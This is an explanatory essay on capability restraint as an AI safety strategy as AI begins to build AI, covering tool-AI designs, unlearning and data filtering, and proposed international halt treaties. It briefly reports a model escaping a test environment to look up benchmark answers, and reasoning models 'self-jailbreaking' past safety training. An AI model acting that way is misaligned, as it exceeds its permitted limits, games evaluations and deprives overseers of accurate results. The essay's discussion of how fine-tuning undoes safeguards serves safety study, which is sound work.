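# Capability restraint as an AI safety strategy, and whether it holds when AI builds AI

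## Capability restraint and recursive self-improvement explained

Capability restraint means limiting what AI systems can do, or how fast developers build more capable ones, for the sake of safety. It matters most at the frontier, which refers to both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most people who favour restraint fear loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests.

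The idea of capability restraint is decades old, but AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, meaning AI systems that an earlier AI system largely designs or trains. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Restraints designed for human researchers may not work when AI does the research.

### Why anyone proposes restraint

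The case for capability restraint starts with the time safety research takes. Researchers need months to find out how a new model behaves, where its training failed and how to monitor it, and much of that work cannot start until the model exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation comes out every six months and researchers need nine months to understand each one. Two years after the first release, the fifth generation is out and the researchers have finished studying two. If AI doubles the pace of development, the ninth generation is out after the same two years, and the researchers have still finished only two. If AI doubles the researchers' pace as well, they will have finished five but will still be four generations behind.

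Real safety work is less of a queue than this, since lessons from one model can carry over to the next, but they don't always. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) points to several safety failures of the past two years that he doubts anyone clearly foresaw. One is the tendency of reasoning models to "self-jailbreak", or reason their way past their own safety training.

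Restraint is one of several things that could keep safety from falling behind. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) groups it with two others as "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

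Carlsmith relates the factors in a simple model. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range, evaluation shows where the frontier and the range lie, and restraint stops the developer from building beyond the range. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition through a dark cave with slime on its walls that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (restraint).

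The model is crude, as Carlsmith says, because capability does not run along a single line and safety is a matter of degree. But it shows how restraint depends on the other tools. Explorers who stand still without using the lamp get no further, and without a flashlight they do not know when to stop. Restraint can prevent a disaster on its own, but only by giving up most of what superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) might offer. Carlsmith calls that outcome "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. To get the benefits as well, somebody has to use the time for safety research.

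In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts great weight on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He argues that it still matters how much time the automated researchers get, even though one might hope they will work so quickly that nobody needs to wait. Conitzer is more sceptical. If humans hand over alignment entirely, building the AI that takes it over is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing what that AI will face.

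### Who does the restraining

Restraint takes different forms depending on who acts. In the narrowest form, a developer builds a limit into one system so that the model cannot or will not do certain things. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out an example in the system card, the technical and safety document, for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had deliberately made Claude, its family of models, less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The company said it did this because recent models can speed up their own development.

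A developer can also hold itself back, which Carlsmith calls individual restraint and divides into two versions. A company with a lead over its rivals can "burn" that lead by using the extra months for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself or wants to reduce the pressure on everyone else. A company can do either without anyone's permission. But a three-month lead allows only three months of extra safety work, and dropping out leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before, though sharing its safety research can reduce the danger somewhat.

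Carlsmith's other category is collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an arrangement among them or an authority above them. Within a country, that authority can be the law. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic restraint because coordinating private actors is an ordinary job of the state, and governments already demand detailed safety cases from nuclear plants and airlines. No such authority exists between countries, so states would have to rely on treaties, inspectors and pressure on those that refuse, with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency as partial models. Carlsmith regards restraint between countries as the hardest case, and much of the dispute over restraint concerns it.

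Arrangements of this kind also differ in severity. A halt stops development beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. Both raise the question of what tests developers must pass before they may advance to the next level. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single long pause during which researchers solve the problem once and for all. He prefers tests at every level that developers can realistically pass, with standards that can change if outsiders who ignore the restrictions begin to catch up.

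The safety dilemma pushes people from individual towards collective restraint. Every developer would prefer that all be careful, but each fears that its own care will hand the lead to a less careful rival. This fear is strongest in a developer that thinks it is the most responsible of the group, because it can then see racing as the cautious choice. Countries face the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a state that holds back alone is exposed to a rival that keeps advancing. A developer that trusts its rivals to hold back may have good reason to do the same, so the dilemma does not prove that everyone must race.

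### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build one with compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power they use to train, run or experiment on AI systems, and they count training compute in operations, or FLOP. The data are mostly text and computer code, and the algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model.

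Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of a vast quantity of text from the fragments before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per fragment. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many proposals for restraint set their limits in compute, partly because pretraining uses so much of it and the amount is so easy to estimate.

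In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the patterns behind the successful ones more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to a version in which a computer checks the answers automatically. This version works best where right and wrong are clear, as when software passes or fails its tests. It takes much longer to judge whether a research programme was worth starting.

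Developers can build a better model by using more compute or by finding better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that achieve the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, it helps developers reach that capability as much as doubling their number of chips would. Finding such methods is a large part of AI researchers' work, and it is the part that matters most if AI takes over their jobs.

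AI already does much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes most of the company's code and runs experiments toward goals set by humans, who are still clearly better at choosing them. On a smaller scale, Conitzer used an ordinary account to ask an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as its computing environment allowed. It did so from one prompt with no further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect with so little compute. The experiment shows that AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but leaves open whether it can find ideas that people would have missed.

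The evidence from the summer of 2026 is less favorable on that point. Salvaggio describes a study in which researchers took questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents before the papers came out. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Models have improved since, so the study is a better guide to which skills come last than to how good models are at those skills now.

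### From assistant to closed loop

People use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different situations, and some arguments about it are really about which one the speaker means.

AI that assists researchers makes them faster but leaves them in charge, and the work that humans still do limits the gain. If AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times faster and humans do the last tenth at their old speed, the research as a whole goes only about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it at most ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. AI that replaces researchers removes that limit because it also does the last tenth, which is choosing the experiments, judging the results and knowing when to give up. Humans might still decide whether to begin the next model and whether to release it.

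In a closed loop, people no longer drive any of the steps, and self-improvement is then "full". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as an arrangement that can include many AI agents, automated graders, data centres and some people, so it need not be one program rewriting its own code. An arrangement counts as a loop if the improvements from one round add to the capacity for making the next. By that standard, a rising share of AI-written code is not yet proof of a loop.

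A closed loop does not guarantee an explosion either. Suppose the first AI-built successor scores ten points higher than its maker on some scale. If each later gain is half the previous one, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the previous one, the gains keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. Nobody knows which of these the real process would resemble.

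The line between replacement and a closed loop is blurry in practice. Conitzer asks what to call a process in which humans only supply hardware and approve the steps that the AI proposes. The humans might lose track of what is going on and keep approving because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who may never dare to overrule a computer that has labelled the defendant "high-risk".

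In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in cybersecurity to gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. One apparently serious suggestion was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the members imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of present AI, while others pictured machines that act freely in the physical world or minds whose reasoning humans could not follow at all.

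### From Good to 2026

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, but people often leave out his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*).

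Unlike Good, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed holding back. In a 2000 essay for the magazine Wired, he argued that humanity should give up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves beyond anyone's control.

The idea of capability restraint reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. No leading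 lab paused. In September 2025 the institute called more broadly for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Self-improvement moved from theory toward practice in 2026, and new companies formed around it, including one named Recursive. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In November, the evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

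These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. By then some of the calls for a slowdown were coming from inside the industry.

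### The questions that divide the positions

People who take the danger seriously disagree about the remedy. Some would limit AI systems themselves, some want states to stop or slow development by treaty, and others would start by slowing the leading companies. Opponents answer that restraint would do more harm than it prevents, or would let those who ignore it shape the future.

Whether capability restraint holds when AI builds AI depends largely on several unsettled questions. Would competitors also hold back, or would they use the pause to catch up? Does a limit on compute still work once AI does the research and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute that a dangerous system needs? If developers limit one model, does the limit carry over to its successor? Could inspectors find a covert project within the response window, the time a party has to act on a rival's secret advance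 before that advance becomes decisive? How long can an agreement last, and what happens when it ends if an overhang has built up, a store of unused compute and methods that allows a sudden jump in capability?

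## Limiting what an AI system can do

Some advocates of restraint would let AI development continue but change what developers build. They think the danger comes from particular kinds of system, so developers could leave out the dangerous abilities and keep most of the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an early version of this idea, called "stunting", in *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer stunts an AI by limiting its intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory.

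John Danaher's 2014 summary of the book for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, lists stunting among Bostrom's methods of "capability control". These methods limit what an AI can do, whereas "motivation selection" shapes what it tries to do. Bostrom thought developers would have to apply either kind before an AI became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

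Bostrom doubted that stunting an AI would accomplish much. If developers limit the AI too little, it may still be able to improve itself until they lose control of it, and if they limit it too much, it is just ordinary software. Withholding information is also unreliable, since a clever enough system may work out the missing facts from the ones it has. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add that stunting mostly gives people more time, during which somebody less careful may build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the stunted one. The notes also say that a limited AI might help people reach a more stable situation, and most later proposals depend on that possibility.

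### Designs for limited systems

The best-known design is tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced in 2011. The writer Gwern quotes his definition in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Karnofsky's comparison, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool shows the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Deceiving the driver would serve no purpose, because the program has no goal of getting the driver to take that route. Karnofsky believed that even a generally intelligent AI could work this way and could help with safety research.

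In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed replacing the single general agent with many AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded resources and in a bounded time. Together the services could cover as many tasks as a general agent, but none of them needs lasting goals. Drexler thought AI development could also be divided this way, with some services proposing algorithms and others testing them, so AI could keep improving without any agent that rewrites itself. He expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, since people could already get what they wanted from services. He did not expect agents to disappear. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed,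 not debated".

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further than Karnofsky and try to design a system without agency from the start. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To find the probability of an answer, the system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of the answer if that theory were true, then adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory with a 70% probability gives a new drug a 10% chance of causing serious harm, while a rival theory with a 30% probability gives it a 60% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, whereas using only the more probable theory would give 10%.

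Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the probability of harm is too high. They also want to stop its predictions from becoming a way of influencing events, as an election forecast might, so users could ask what would happen in a world where the AI does not exist. Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so they expect more compute to make the system both more accurate and safer. That would be an attractive property, but the paper is a research plan, and its safety argument depends on real training coming close to that solution.

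In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once until they can guarantee that such systems are secure. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car, for example, acts by itself but can only drive, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may surpass every biologist but only at that task. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI", so his term covers some that Karnofsky would class as agents. He believes they can provide almost everything people want from human-level general AI. To hold developers to these restrictions, he calls for legal limits on computing power and strict liability for whoever builds a system with all three properties.

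### Ways to withhold a capability

Most developers build general models instead of these designs, then try to withhold particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

The simplest way to limit what an AI system can do is to restrict access to it. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, screen requests and reserve some uses for customers it has vetted. But this fails once the developer publishes the weights, the files of parameters that let anyone run and modify the model. A developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can easily remove these refusals, and the model may not refuse even before it is modified. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, according to the US standards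 agency NIST.

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Developers usually do this by training the model further to disrupt its handling of the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and find that attackers can consistently undo such protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). One explanation is that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, so a little training on the relevant subject brings it back.

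Filtering avoids this problem by removing the material before the model learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether it concerned dangerous biology. Fewer than 10% of documents needed the classifier, and the whole process used less than 1% of the training compute. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term list, about 8% of the main training data.

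The researchers then tested the models on questions about harmless biology that is related to weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no loss of general knowledge.

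The researchers also attacked their own models, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those protections, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Teaching models false biology worked much less well than leaving the subject out, and it often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

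But filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when someone gave it to them. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each of which came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but attacks that combined fine-tuning with the open book defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of that knowledge.

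These models were small, and the test measured knowledge of facts. A stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed, and some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, depend more on skill than on facts.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro result

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger scale with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model is K3 with much more post-training, chiefly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its ability to break into software rose steadily as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to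 "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version that Moonshot trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

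Post-training without the removal would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker with only one target and one chance, but an attacker who can choose among many targets would hardly notice.

The most likely explanation is that general coding skill made up for most of the missing material. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, write a program and fix it when it fails. Models learn all of these skills from ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot's test also resembles the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, because the model gets the source code and a hint but still needs the skill to use them.

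The result is not conclusive, because K3.1 Pro started from K3. The model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training, and the new post-training may have made it better at using that knowledge. To rule this out, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without any security material. Still, K3 scored only 33.3% with that knowledge, so the later training must have contributed a great deal even without the security tasks.

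Moonshot's standard for release is also weaker than a fixed limit. The company defends the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro may have added little to what attackers could already download. But a standard that depends on what others have released allows more hacking ability each time they release a stronger model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of the weights in early November, and nobody can now take back the copies.

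### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even a successful AI tool may later be turned into an agent. Gwern's essay argues that people will do this because agents are worth more and think better.

The economic argument is that a person who has to approve each action limits the speed of the whole process, by Amdahl's law, so the better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing that person. The person may also stop contributing much. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the humans were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

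Gwern's argument about intelligence is more unusual. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. These choices are all actions, even if none of them affects the outside world. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions. So, given enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool and will sometimes do better.

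Recent models mostly support Gwern's argument. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting. Such training can also lead a model to take initiative that nobody asked for. Constantin notes that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this is to be expected, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent.

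Defenders of tools can reply that the argument does not show how much better agents will be. If most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text, a tool could have nearly all of it. But this also suggests that turning a tool into an agent would take little extra work, since anyone who has the tool can connect it to a program that carries out its suggestions.

Bengio and colleagues give a better answer to Gwern's point about intelligence. They agree that choosing good experiments matters but argue that it does not require an agent. A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can calculate which experiment would be most informative, and a person can decide whether to run it. If they are right, science could get much of the benefit that Gwern attributes to agency without using agents. Nobody has shown that this approach works as well as reinforcement learning at the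 frontier, and it does not reduce the economic pressure to build agents.

Aguirre's proposal addresses that pressure by outlawing the most dangerous competitors to tools, so tools would not need to win in a free market. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. Whether rivals would obey such a law depends more on competition than on how AI systems are designed.

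Even if nobody removes the human, a tool may recommend its own use as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the user has. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The tool can recommend this without any desire for freedom, and a user who has learned to trust its plans may agree. Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem because it gives probabilities instead of plans. But a user could ask it how likely each of a hundred plans is to succeed and choose the most likely one, even if that plan is to build an agent.

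### Why AI research is the hardest ability to withhold

The ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement is AI research, which is much harder to filter out than dangerous biology. A model can know nothing about enhancing viruses and still be useful to nearly everyone. AI research consists largely of coding, mathematics and experimental design, which are also among the most valuable things a model can do. A developer who removed them would be left with the useless software that Bostrom warned about. Removing only the papers on language models would keep the model more useful, but the Kimi result suggests that it would also do less to limit AI research. A model that programs well can read those papers when the work begins.

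Restricting access looks more practical, and Anthropic's limit on Claude's help with building language models is an early example. But the same request can serve different purposes, since code that speeds up training a weather model may also speed up training a language model. A user can also split a forbidden project into parts that look harmless.

The larger problem is that the people best placed to misuse a model's ability to do AI research are the frontier developers, because they have the compute to act on the model's results. A company can keep the dangerous version of its model away from outsiders, who are the main worry with biological weapons, but limiting customers' access does not slow a developer that uses the full model to work on its own next system.

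Taking away the model's agency does not help much either. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for improving its training method, of which five work, and has to test them all to find out which. If a tool that only predicts experimental results ranks the ideas so well that four of the five are among the first 20, the laboratory can test just those 20 and get four times as many improvements per test. The numbers are invented, but a narrow tool like this, with no goals and no ability to act, can still speed up the development of whatever the laboratory wants to build, including an unrestricted agent.

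The designers of limited systems know that their systems could be used to build other AI, and some intend it. Drexler's services include automated AI development. Bengio and colleagues list building superintelligent AI as one of the three main uses of Scientist AI, because they think using a non-agentic system for that work is safer than using agents. They may be right about that, but the limits on Scientist AI would not automatically apply to the systems it helped build, and a less careful laboratory could also use its predictions.

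Withholding all ability to do AI research would also hurt safety research. Carlsmith points out that restraint is difficult partly because it must leave room for the alignment research it is meant to buy time for. Alignment researchers, like capability researchers, write code, train models and design experiments, often on the same systems, so a model too weak to speed up capability research would probably be poor at alignment research too.

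Limits on a system's design can make that system less dangerous without slowing the development of other systems. Aguirre's limits on computing power could affect more systems, because they apply to each new training run whether a human, a tool or an agent thought of the method. But governments would have to enforce them, and developers in countries without such limits could carry on.

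## Stopping or slowing AI by international agreement

A limit on training in one country does not stop developers in another, so the most ambitious proposals for restraint are treaties. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the full text of a proposed agreement to halt AI development, possibly for decades, until it can continue safely. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposed "Plan A", a slowdown of about ten years, after which development would resume. It calls a complete stop "Plan S".

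### The case for a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it. Developers train an AI and then try to find out what goals it has learned, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system much smarter than its makers. Scher and colleagues expect developers to reach superintelligence before they solve that problem. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which many experts consider about right, would justify a halt, because it is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power.

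If one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause disaster, restraint by the careful ones can only delay it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares these delays with plans in which American companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work, which might leave only a couple of months to finish that work.

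Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development early because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. They also want to stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, and this might be impossible to verify.

Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously speed up AI research enough to cause this problem. METR's October 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work suggests that this is no longer true. A halt starting now would probably need the more invasive controls that its designers hoped to avoid.

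### What the draft agreement contains

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes its decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and adjust the rules. Most of the rules depend on the amount of training compute:

| Training run | Compute | Rule |
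|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take six times the maximum, and between 50 and 100 existing models were already over it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods. They set a separate limit on older models because many have open weights that nobody can recall. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains in hacking after further training show how much such training can add to one of these models.

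To enforce the limits, the coalition would gather AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and to place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to about 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would take impractically long. Owners would keep ownership of their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are.

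The most controversial part of the agreement is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. That is below the agreement's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in three days. So the agreement would prohibit or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but hope this ban can stay narrow enough to do little harm outside AI. They also think inspectors could track many of the people able to break it, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total.

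People could keep using the AI they already have, including chatbots, which would run on monitored chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would continue, and the technical body could approve training above the limit for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations. But the public would lose the next generation of general models and whatever those might have made possible.

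Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, would face sanctions first. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb those countries' data centres. Treaties usually leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues write them into the text because they think a clear threat deters better. Carlsmith notes that such enforcement risks war between great powers.

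Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they sketch one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
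3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve alignment and prepare for the social effects of superintelligence.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The first two stages are much easier to imagine than the rest because they require neither country to give up any capability. Most of the difficulty comes in the third stage, when both would have to accept limits on their most valuable technology.

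### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040*, a story told year by year, as a recommendation. The story assumes that the American government makes good choices while other countries follow their own interests. In it, an international deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, after a series of alarming advances. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its government would share some of the American fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each country can audit. At first, nobody trains new models.

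In the early 2030s companies start training again, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035 they pause when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then spend five years on alignment research, among other things. By 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and work towards superintelligence resumes.

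The last date is the least firm. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the pause could last indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

Plan A restrains the last step to superintelligence much more than it restrains AI's effects on ordinary life. Even in the plan's slow years, change would be faster than anything people have lived through. AI at the level of the best experts could do most jobs. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid work. A "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else.

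Kokotajlo also wants the progress to be reversible. By the mid-2030s the world would have far more chips than in 2029, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, so that each country's data centres are exposed to its rival. If the deal fails, each side is supposed to destroy its own chips before the other can seize them.

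### Why Plan A does not stop for good

Alexander gives several reasons why a very long halt would be dangerous. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and if this one did so after decades in which nobody had learned how to align advanced AI, the race would resume where it left off. A covert project might also run throughout the halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and methods would improve until somebody could train a dangerous system on hardware too small for inspectors to notice. Plan A is an attempt to finish the safety work before any of this happens.

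Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem, accepting that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They propose making it as hard as possible to cheat on the agreement or leave it, whereas Plan A is meant to shorten the time for which the agreement is needed.

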